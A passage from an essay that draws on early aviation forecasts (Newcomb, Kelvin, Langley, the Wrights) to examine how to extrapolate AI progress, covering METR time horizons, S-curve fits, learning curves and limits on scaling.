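| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 32 | 24 | None | 2 |

The largest copy can't lift even its own weight. Newcomb saw the same pattern in animals. Insects are the most numerous flyers, and as size increases, the series ends with the condor, which weighs much less than a man and was said to fly with difficulty after a big meal. So he expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

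His arithmetic was correct, but he kept the speed fixed when he compared machines of different sizes. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the machine in the last row could carry 64 buttons if it flew twice as fast. Newcomb himself wrote in the same article that a sloping wing can bear "any required weight" if it moves fast enough.

Flying faster takes more power. In level flight, an aircraft needs

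power = weight × speed / (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency),

where the lift-to-drag ratio is the number of pounds the wings hold up for each pound of air resistance. If the wings and propellers are equally good, the machine in the last row needs twice as much power per pound as the one in the first. Newcomb's law therefore doesn't set a maximum size for aircraft. It means that bigger ones need better engines, wings or propellers.

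Newcomb expected engines to make things worse, because doubling a steam engine's dimensions would multiply its weight by eight but its power by less than eight. But he wrote about steam and electric engines, and the machine he mentioned in his opening sentence, built by Samuel Langley, already had a petrol engine.

Strength was a more serious difficulty, since thinner wings weigh less but break more easily. In 1901 Newcomb wished for a metal sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size would weigh just over a tonne, but it would flop. Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a designer could avoid the problem by changing the design as the machine grew, in effect combining many small machines. Newcomb agreed that his law held only for machines "on the same model throughout", but he couldn't see how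 to apply the combined forces. The Wrights didn't need a new metal, because they stretched cloth over two light wooden wings, one above the other, and braced them with wires.

Newcomb also asked how anyone would land. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the passage, in which a pilot darts through the air at several hundred feet per second and falls "a dead mass" once he stops. A wing ten feet square might need that speed to hold up a man. The Wrights' aircraft had about five times the wing area, so it could fly much more slowly, and a pilot can slow further just above the ground by raising the nose. Newcomb also thought any breakdown would be fatal, but an aircraft whose engine stops can glide. The Wrights had made over 700 glides without an engine in 1902, so this premise was false before he published it.

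He had more hope for airships because, unlike aeroplanes, they benefit from being larger. Doubling an airship's dimensions gives it eight times the lift but only four times the air resistance at a given speed. He limited his doubts about aeroplanes to known materials and forces, but within those limits he called the case against practical long-distance flight as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact could be.

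That sentence is in the 1906 reprint, nearly three years after the Wrights first flew. The reprint is less hopeful than the original in at least one place. Today in Science History quotes the 1903 article as saying that the twentieth century would "quite likely" see natural forces that let us fly between continents faster than a bird, where the reprint has only "not impossible". The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reports that Newcomb still didn't believe there had been much practical progress. After Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted Newcomb's "demonstration" against him.

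The proofs about transformers are similar. They assume a fixed number of steps, and developers got around the limits by allowing more. When someone presents a limit like this, it is worth checking what they have held fixed and whether engineers can change it.

### Kelvin and the New York Times

The physicist Lord Kelvin gave much less of an argument. When an army officer, Baden Baden-Powell, invited him to join the Aeronautical Society in 1896, Kelvin replied that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from any of the trials he had heard of. Pritchard prints the reply in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*. In a newspaper interview in April 1902, Kelvin ruled out balloons as well, saying that no motive power could drive one through the air and that neither balloons nor aeroplanes would ever be practically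 successful.

Kelvin was already wrong about the balloon. In October 1901 Alberto Santos-Dumont had flown a powered airship around the Eiffel Tower and won the Deutsch Prize, a flight that the engineer Octave Chanute described in The Popular Science Monthly (1904). Kelvin could have replied that a prize flight isn't a practical service. But he offered only his opinion and the poor results of other people's trials against aeroplanes, and neither shows that a better machine could not fly.

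The machine in the Potomac belonged to Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. His assistant Charles Manly was aboard and came out of the water confident that the principle was sound. Two days later the *New York Times* published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, a mocking editorial that made two serious arguments.

One was about precision. The writer thought that Langley's calculations were probably right, but that no workshop can build a machine exactly as its designer calculated, and that a flying machine leaves almost no room for error. This argument assumes that nobody can correct an error in the air. If the pilot can level the wings and raise or lower the nose, a slightly crooked machine can still fly.

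The other argument is the one Kokotajlo later gave to his imaginary sceptic, Longs, that evolution took a very long time to produce birds. If a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to become a good flyer, and a bird with no wings needs ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might build a flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wrights needed 69 days, as EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* calculates with some pleasure. (EAA is the Experimental Aircraft Association.)

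The writer was probably joking about the number, which he set at a thousand times the figure for birds without giving a reason. But he did argue that machines should develop more slowly because a bird wants to fly and keeps trying until it can, while a machine is only passive matter. This is wrong about evolution, because a bird's efforts don't give its chicks better wings. It also leaves out the engineers, who can keep trying until the machine flies, and who can change a wing on purpose and test it the same afternoon.

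Langley tried again on 8 December and failed again. Two days later, according to Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011), the *Times* advised him to stop wasting his time and money, because "Life is short". The Wrights flew the following week. The editorial was reasonable advice for Langley, since his machine wasn't close to working. But it would have been a mistake to conclude from his crashes that nobody else's machine would work.

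Those crashes were weak evidence even before the Wrights flew. A machine that can't fly will always crash, but the first full-size version of a machine that can fly will usually crash too, say nine times in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, which raises a 50% belief that flight is impossible to about 53%. The second crash adds very little because it involved the same machine and launch method.

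### The better engine lost

Langley's engine produced about 52 horsepower, while the Wrights' produced about 12 at a similar weight. If only the power-to-weight ratio had mattered, Langley would have flown first.

Langley had also flown steam-powered models, with nobody aboard, for more than half a mile in 1896. His full-size machine had largely the same layout but was three or four times larger, and Newcomb's law covers this kind of enlargement. Multiplying every dimension by four gives a wing spar 16 times the cross-section but 64 times the weight to hold up, so each square inch bears four times the load. Newcomb was wrong about flight, but his reasoning was a good warning about enlarging a model, as Langley did.

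Langley's side believed the launching gear had caught the machine as it left, while others blamed the structure. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* says the machine flew only after Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later, and even then barely. Curtiss was fighting the Wrights over patents and wanted it to fly, so his need to change it suggests that the launching gear wasn't the only problem. Manly also had no way to roll the machine level if a gust tipped it sideways.

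The Wrights worked on control first. Their pilot could twist the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, which let him stay level or bank into a turn. They practised this on gliders for years before adding an engine. An ordinary engine was good enough by then, partly because the efficient propellers they had designed reduced the power they needed.

The inventor Hiram Maxim's work also suggests that enough power alone didn't make flight possible. Maxim recalled that when he began his experiments, few people believed a large machine could ever lift itself by its own power. In 1894 his steam-driven machine rose from its track. Newcomb knew about this, and he took Maxim's failure to follow it up as further evidence that the difficulties were insurmountable. It is better evidence that lifting a machine and controlling it were separate problems, since engineers solved the first about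 nine years before anyone solved both.

### Did engines decide the date?

Kokotajlo had heard that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds and experimented tirelessly. He accepts this, but thinks it explains only who invented the aeroplane. He argues that improvements in engines determined the decade in which it was invented, and that without the Wrights somebody else would have flown soon afterwards.

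Kokotajlo's evidence is a graph of engines' power-to-weight ratios over time, which his research assistant Amogh Nanjajjar compiled. The ratio rises and reaches that of bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. The data are rough. Nanjajjar couldn't find figures for many engines, and most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which understates the engines' ratios, though Kokotajlo checked that this doesn't affect the two best steam engines. The figure for birds comes from a single species, but Kokotajlo argues that doubling or halving it would hardly change the picture, which is plausible because the graph covers a wide range.

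The bigger problem is that flight was invented only once. If engines did not affect the date and flight was equally likely to arrive at any time in a fifty-year period, it would still have had a 20% chance of arriving within five years of engines matching birds. If engines did decide the date, the chance might be 80%, so the likelihood ratio would be 4. That is some evidence, and Kokotajlo deserves credit for guessing the result before he saw the engine data. But he already knew when the Wrights flew, and anyone can search the 1890s for other things that improved just in time, such as gliders.

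The power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle isn't a physical threshold either. By the equation for power, an aircraft with twice the lift-to-drag ratio needs half the power, so the engine an inventor needs depends on the rest of the design. Kokotajlo reports that the Wrights' engine had a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle. If so, Langley's had about four times the ratio of bird muscle, and it still wasn't enough for his design. This fits Kokotajlo's view that extra power makes a working design easier to find but doesn't rescue a bad one. It also shows that a fourfold surplus may not make the search easy.

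His claim about the decade is better supported than his claim about the key variable. Santos-Dumont flew an aeroplane in Paris in 1906, with a much stronger engine than the Wrights' and a very different design. His work wasn't entirely independent of theirs, because Chanute had told French enthusiasts about the Wrights' gliders in 1903. Still, without the Wrights, someone else would very probably have flown an aeroplane before the 1920s.

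Someone in 1895 could have used the engine data to predict that flight would come fairly soon, but not whether it would come in 1896 or 1910. They would also have had to choose engines as the thing to measure, even though Maxim's machine could already lift itself and control was the unsolved problem. Someone who forecasts AI from the amount of computation has to make the same choice before knowing the outcome.

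### How AI differs from flight

Birds showed that heavy objects can fly, just as brains show that matter can think. Newcomb considered the argument from birds natural and plausible, but he objected that a flying machine, unlike a bird, would have to carry a pilot as 150 pounds of dead weight. He believed that a man was heavier than any bird that flies. His objection was fair on the evidence he had, although the largest pterosaurs, whose bones were not found until 1971, probably weighed more than a man.

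The argument from brains is stronger in this respect. A brain already does everything human-level AI would have to do, whereas people had to extrapolate from small birds to aircraft that could carry a passenger. But the existence of brains is no evidence that a particular machine, such as a network trained mainly on text, can reach human level, just as the existence of birds was no evidence that the wings of Langley's aircraft would hold.

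Success in flight was also easy to recognise, because the machine had to stay up under the pilot's control. People still argued about whether flight was practical, as Newcomb did in 1908, and the longest of the Wrights' first flights lasted only 59 seconds. But nobody had to agree on a definition of flight to tell whether a machine had flown. AI researchers don't agree on what would count as human-level intelligence, and a system can surpass people at mathematics yet fail to notice that you need to bring your car to a car wash.

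The Wrights also had the advantage of being able to find out why a design failed. Their 1901 glider produced much less lift than they had calculated. In a 1908 speech quoted in Aviation Quotations, Wilbur Wright recalled saying in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, so a forecast from the leading expert in 1901 would have been 48 years too pessimistic, an error in the same direction as Kelvin's.

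Engineers of the time calculated lift with the formula

lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient,

where k was a constant and the coefficient depended on the shape and angle of the wing. The accepted value of k was 0.005. The Wrights worked out from their own tests that it was closer to 0.0033, so the old value overstated lift by about half. They also built a small wind tunnel and measured the coefficient for a large number of model wings. The glider they designed from these results in 1902 flew well.

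They therefore learned a great deal from their 1901 failure about what to fix, but almost nothing about whether flight was possible. AI researchers can sometimes do something similar, as when Yang and colleagues kept an image generator unchanged and added a planner. But no known quantity is comparable to lift, in that an engineer could measure it in a small network and use it to calculate whether a large one will run a company competently. Test scores are the nearest substitute, and a model's score on one test can be a poor predictor of its score on another.

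### The inventions we don't talk about

A reference class is the set of past cases used as a guide to a new one. People who cite the Wrights usually draw theirs from inventions that worked, because those have the famous stories. If experts dismiss 100 proposed inventions and 10 succeed, but writers retell every success and only one failure in ten, readers will hear about 10 successes and 9 failures. They will conclude that dismissive experts are wrong more than half the time, when the true figure is 10%.

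Newcomb supplied some of the missing cases himself. In the 1901 article, he recalled that Congress had paid for an expedition to Texas to try to make rain by setting off dynamite in the sky. Supporters of the plan ridiculed the scientists who called it absurd. Newcomb agreed with the scientists and compared the plan to raising the tide in New York Harbor with explosives. He was right, though hardly anyone quotes him on it. He also mentioned squaring the circle, which people attempted for thousands of years before mathematicians proved it impossible with a compass and straightedge.

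He generalized from these cases that when many people have failed to solve a problem, later success almost always requires discovering something they did not know existed. The aeroplane was an exception, since its cloth, wood, wire and petrol engine were all familiar. But investors who assumed the opposite, that a doubted invention will probably work, would have paid for the dynamite.

The optimism of the time is also subject to a selection effect. According to Pritchard, the Aeronautical Society was founded in 1866 and had 39 members and £15 by March 1897. Baden-Powell, who ran it, wrote that year that aerial navigation was "no mere wild dream" and would probably matter in the next great war. He was much closer to the truth than Kelvin. However, the society's members would have been hopeful whether or not flight was near, because people without hope didn't join. Kelvin gave his lack of faith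 as his reason for not joining. The same is true to some extent of AI companies, whose staff tend to be people who already expected AI to work.

Fusion power, which still has no working power station, is a useful comparison with flight. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy.

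| | Powered flight | Fusion power | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in nature | Birds | Stars | Human brains |
| Is the example the right size? | Too small, most people thought | Far too big | Yes |
| Is success easy to recognise? | Yes | Yes, a plant sells electricity | No |
| How quickly can builders test an idea? | In days, with kites and gliders | Often in years, with large machines | In days for small networks, in months for the largest |

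The Sun is a poor model for a power station, which has to produce heat far more intensely in a far smaller space. A cubic metre of the Sun's core gives off less heat than the same volume of human bodies, and the Sun is hot because it is enormous. Newcomb's squares and cubes apply here too, since a larger volume makes more heat relative to the surface through which the heat escapes. The same relation pushes many designs towards big, expensive machines, and a team that waits ten years for its next machine can't learn the way the Wrights did in 1902.

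Fusion researchers have also passed a milestone that sounds like the one Kokotajlo chose for flight. In December 2022 an American laboratory used lasers to deliver 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Someone who treated the pellet's energy gain as the key threshold and expected the remaining details to take a few years would have left out most of the engineering.

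In the last row of the table, AI looks more like flight than fusion. Developers can run thousands of small experiments and copy whatever works, which is a good reason to expect faster progress than in fusion. This reason is weaker if the abilities they want appear only in the largest networks, where a single attempt takes months and a lot of money.

Neither Kelvin's lack of faith nor Langley's two crashes was good evidence against a machine that flew within weeks of the second crash, and similar doubts and blunders should count for little against AI. But the history of flight can't be used to predict when AI will succeed. Someone watching an early prototype fail doesn't know whether success is weeks away, as it was for flight in 1903, or decades away, as it was for fusion in 1955. The history also doesn't show how capable AI can become. The Wrights showed that one combination of wings, engine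 and controls could carry a person, but not how far such machines could go. Brooks can therefore accept the whole story and still compare human-level AI to a trip to the Moon.

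## How far a trend can be extended

Aircraft got much faster for about sixty years after the Wrights flew, and then they almost stopped getting faster. These are some of the official speed records:

| Year | Speed (km/h) | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 41 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis |
| 1913 | 204 | Deperdussin Monocoque |
| 1923 | 429 | Curtiss R2C-1 |
| 1934 | 709 | Macchi M.C.72, a seaplane |
| 1945 | 976 | Gloster Meteor, a jet |
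| 1956 | 1,822 | Fairey Delta 2 |
| 1965 | 3,332 | Lockheed YF-12A |
| 1976 | 3,530 | Lockheed SR-71 |

No crewed jet has officially beaten the last of these, which is listed in *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, an entry in the archive of the FAI, the federation that ratifies aviation records.

Between 1945 and 1965, the air speed record doubled about every 11 years. If that trend had continued, the record would be about 140,000 km/h in 2026, more than three times the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

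The opposite mistake was just as easy to make. In 1939 a piston-engine aircraft reached 755 km/h, and no other piston aircraft beat that speed for thirty years. Anyone who plotted only piston aircraft would have thought that speed had peaked, when jets were about to double it.

### Physics, cost and demand

The SR-71 was close to a physical limit. Air heats up when it comes to rest against a fast aircraft, and its temperature, counted from absolute zero, is multiplied by roughly

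1 + 0.2 × M²,

where M is the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. If the outside air is at −56°C, this gives about 416°C at Mach 3.3. FAI (2016) reports that the engines approached 427°C on the record flight. At twice that speed the formula gives over 1,800°C, which would melt titanium.

Even this limit applied only to one kind of aircraft. The X-15 rocket plane had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. It showed that people could fly faster, but it was an expensive research aircraft that another plane had to carry into the air, and it did not show that anyone had much reason to fly that fast.

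Airliners stopped getting faster well below any such limit. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives cruising speeds of 525 knots for the Boeing 707 of the 1960s and 480 to 510 knots for the airliners of 2009. The main reason is fuel use. According to Slate, drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so flying 10% faster means about 21% more drag. Newer engines also save fuel by moving more air at a lower speed, which favours slower aircraft.

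Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it served a small, wealthy market, and many countries banned supersonic flights over land because of their noise. An engineer in 1970 could have correctly predicted that supersonic airliners would work and still been wrong to expect most passengers to be flying on one by 2000.

Meanwhile, flying kept getting safer. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives figures from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra for the risk of dying each time a passenger boards a commercial flight:

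| Period | Boardings for each death | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk has roughly halved every decade. Barnett suggests that better technology, extensive training and the work of regulators all contributed.

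IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. But 394 people died on board in 2025, up from 244 in 2024, and two crashes caused more than three quarters of the 2025 deaths. Fatal accidents are now so rare that one bad year is weak evidence that the trend toward safer flying has ended.

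In 1980, someone who measured aviation by its speed record would have thought progress was nearly over, yet most of the improvement in deaths per boarding was still to come. This favours the view that AI's reliability will improve slowly, since it shows a technology can keep getting more dependable for half a century after its top performance levels off. A forecast about AI therefore also depends heavily on which measure the forecaster uses.

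### Learning curves and forecast errors

Aircraft factories also provided one of the standard tools for forecasting technology. In 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright, who wasn't related to the brothers, reported that the cost of an aircraft fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. As a formula,

cost of the nth aircraft = cost of the first × n⁻ᵇ,

where b depends on how quickly the factory learns. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, b is about 0.32. The second aircraft costs 80% as much as the first, the fourth 64% and the 1,024th about 11%. But the first doubling takes one extra aircraft, and the tenth takes 512.

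Under Wright's law, cost falls at a steady yearly rate only while total output keeps doubling at regular intervals. A factory that has built 1,000 aircraft and builds 100 a year needs ten years for the next doubling and twenty for the one after that.

Moore's law, in its general form, predicts that cost falls by a steady percentage each year, regardless of output. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that when either Moore's law or Wright's law predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, and by a similar amount. But if AI companies stopped increasing their spending, Moore's law would predict that progress continues at the same pace, while Wright's law would predict that it slows.

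In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how quickly forecasts that extend past trends go wrong. They used cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. Starting from past dates in each record, they calculated the average yearly change over the previous five years and extended it by up to twenty years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

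In their simplest model, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from unpredictable good and bad years, which add up over time. The second comes from getting the trend itself slightly wrong, and it grows faster because a small error in the slope moves the forecast further off course every year. Taking square roots gives the typical error, here as a multiple of an ordinary year's fluctuation:

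| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because a good or bad year tends to be followed by another like it. A version of the formula that allowed for this matched the errors well. In the longest forecasts, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted.

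These results are encouraging for people who extend trends, but Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't clearly improved, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. They chose which to drop using the whole record, so a forecaster at the start wouldn't have known which trends to avoid. Forecasts for the trends they kept were also uncertain. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, yet Farmer and Lafond gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

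### METR's series

The AI trend that people most often extend is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a person by paying professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurements and used an expert's estimate instead.

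METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. It amounts to

odds of success = (h / t)ᵝ,

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is five hours and β is 1. On a five-hour task the odds are even. On a ten-hour task they are 1 to 2, or a 33% chance of success, and on a task of two and a half hours they are 2 to 1, or 67%.

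The main points in the series are these:

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from the table that METR (2026) published in January with Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the measure. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When horizons double every three months, a 20% cut equals about one month of progress.

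The choice of tasks made a bigger difference. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. The larger set of tasks in the January version raised that estimate by more than half, although the model hadn't changed. METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error, which shows how wide those margins are.

The doubling time depends on where the forecaster starts counting. Here are METR's estimates from January, with what each would imply for a model that starts at 16 hours:

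| Trend since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 210 hours, about five working weeks |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 760 hours, about 19 working weeks |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 4,700 hours, over two working years |

Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts got better as they used more of the past, at least up to 16 years of it, which would favour the slowest of these trends. But that trend has so far underestimated progress. If horizons had doubled every seven months after GPT-5, as METR's original report estimated, they would have reached about ten and a half hours by July 2026, even on the newer set of tasks. Mythos had passed that by the spring. The rate of progress had probably changed, so older data are of little use for estimating it. But a trend that starts in 2024 rests on only two years of data,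 which makes errors in its slope more likely.

### Running out of long tasks

Since May 2026, METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. They are unreliable because a model's horizon depends mostly on tasks that it sometimes fails, and the best models now fail few of METR's tasks.

Suppose there were only five tasks of about 16 hours, and we used the formula above with β at 1. A model that completed three of them would have a horizon of 24 hours, and a model that completed four would have a horizon of 64 hours. That one extra success would look like about nine months of progress on the slowest of METR's trends.

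Longer tasks take a lot of work to make. Four people attempting a 100-hour task would need 400 hours between them, so twenty such tasks would take about four years of one person's work. METR also can't make long tasks by combining short ones. It counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a company could split them among many workers.

We also don't know that longer tasks are always harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Among tasks that take weeks, difficulty could again stay nearly flat or it could rise steeply, and nobody will know until someone tests models on them.

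METR's chart still ended with Mythos when Nguyen and Fithian analysed it in October 2026. A different measure includes a slightly later model but gives a much slower trend. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 sets of questions from different fields to test models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 was right about half the time on questions that would take a person roughly three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. As with aircraft, two reasonable measures of the same technology give very different forecasts. The tasks differ from METR's, so we can't attribute the whole gap between three minutes and 16 hours to written reasoning and tools.

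### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

Early in an S-curve, the ceiling is too far away to have much effect. The table below compares a quantity that doubles every period with two S-curves that start at the same size and almost the same rate of growth:

| Period | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
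| 7 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 24,680 |

After five periods, the lower S-curve is only 3% below the exponential, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. By the tenth period, it is at half the exponential's value, while the other S-curve is still within about 1% of the exponential. One reason METR gives for not fitting S-curves is that small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, a close exponential fit should not be treated as evidence that there is no ceiling.

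In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data on 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. They found that growth stopped speeding up on 6 June 2025, the curve's inflection point. METR had placed that point far in the future.

The two groups disagreed partly because they measured errors differently. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counted equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizon in minutes, so missing a two-hour horizon by half counted 900 times as much as missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon by half. Their curve therefore depends mostly on the last few models.

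Later models have ruled out that curve. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the data of the time. The curve typically missed a model's horizon by only about five minutes, so its ceiling must have been below about five hours, or about eight if we allow for the higher scores on METR's newer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 passed both figures within weeks of when the paper came out in February 2026.

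Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a precise forecast. They also proposed a model in which a system's horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for training in step-by-step reasoning. They estimated that the first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026.

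They proved that multiplying several S-curves together can produce near-exponential growth as long as new ones keep arriving. The speed record grew in much this way, as jets took over from piston engines. On this view, anyone who extends METR's trend is implicitly predicting further inventions as important as reasoning.

The two-part model stays close to METR's original exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Both curves were too low for the spring of 2026, but the predicted flattening is still untested because METR's measurements end just before it. The other evidence is mixed. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's research tasks shows slow growth from June to October. Over roughly the same months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 10% to over 60%, though that test covers one kind of puzzle and is weak evidence about long jobs.

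### What could slow the trend

Some of the growth since 2024 may have come from companies shifting computation to reasoning training, which they can do only once. When reasoning models first appeared, developers used little computation to train them to reason, so they could increase the amount very quickly. If this training rose from 1% to 50% of a company's computation while the total tripled, it would grow 150-fold. After that, its share could at most double, and any further growth would have to come from a larger total.

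Training data could also run short. Developers have increased the amount of text they train on much faster than people write new text. Reasoning training partly avoids this shortage, because a model can attempt the same problem many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as it often can in programming and mathematics. Checking whether a model has managed a company well takes longer. If data became the limit, progress might continue on tasks like METR's but slow on the messier work that people want to predict.

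Electricity is a physical limit as well as a financial one. If the largest data centre used one gigawatt and its demand tripled every year, it would need 81 gigawatts after four years, about a sixth of the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips would reduce the demand, and developers could spread the work over many sites. But new power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so even a company with unlimited money might have to wait.

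Cost may limit the trend sooner. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise about fivefold a year, a figure Raffel used in his comparison with the Boeing 747, and no company can sustain that growth for long. However, crossing the Atlantic in half the time saves a passenger only a few hours, while a model that can finish a month's work instead of a week's might be worth several times as much. Investors could therefore keep paying for more capable models long after airlines would have stopped paying for faster planes. That would require customers to trust the model with the longer job, so slow progress in reliability could also reduce the money available for improving skill.

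### AI that speeds up AI research

The trend could also steepen if AI systems did more of the work of building their successors. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its time horizons are more relevant to this kind of work than to most jobs.

Speeding up one part of research has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose writing code takes 40 days of a 100-day project and AI makes it ten times faster. The project would then take 64 days, so research would go about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make research only about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60 days of work would remain. The gain would be much bigger if AI also chose better experiments or needed fewer of them, since experiments use computation that companies can't expand quickly.

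It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up people's work. METR (2026) reports that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on how long each task takes, so METR is changing the design of its studies. Even if programmers do work faster, AI progress would not necessarily speed up, for the reason the 100-day project shows.

A small feedback effect could still make a large difference if it lasted. Suppose horizons now double every four months. At a steady pace, they would grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in 40 months. If AI's help made each doubling 10% quicker than the last, the same growth would take 26 months. If research got harder and each doubling took 10% longer than the last, it would take 64 months. After three doublings, the faster case would be only about a month ahead of the steady pace and the slower case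 about a month behind, which is too small a difference to detect when companies release models at irregular intervals.
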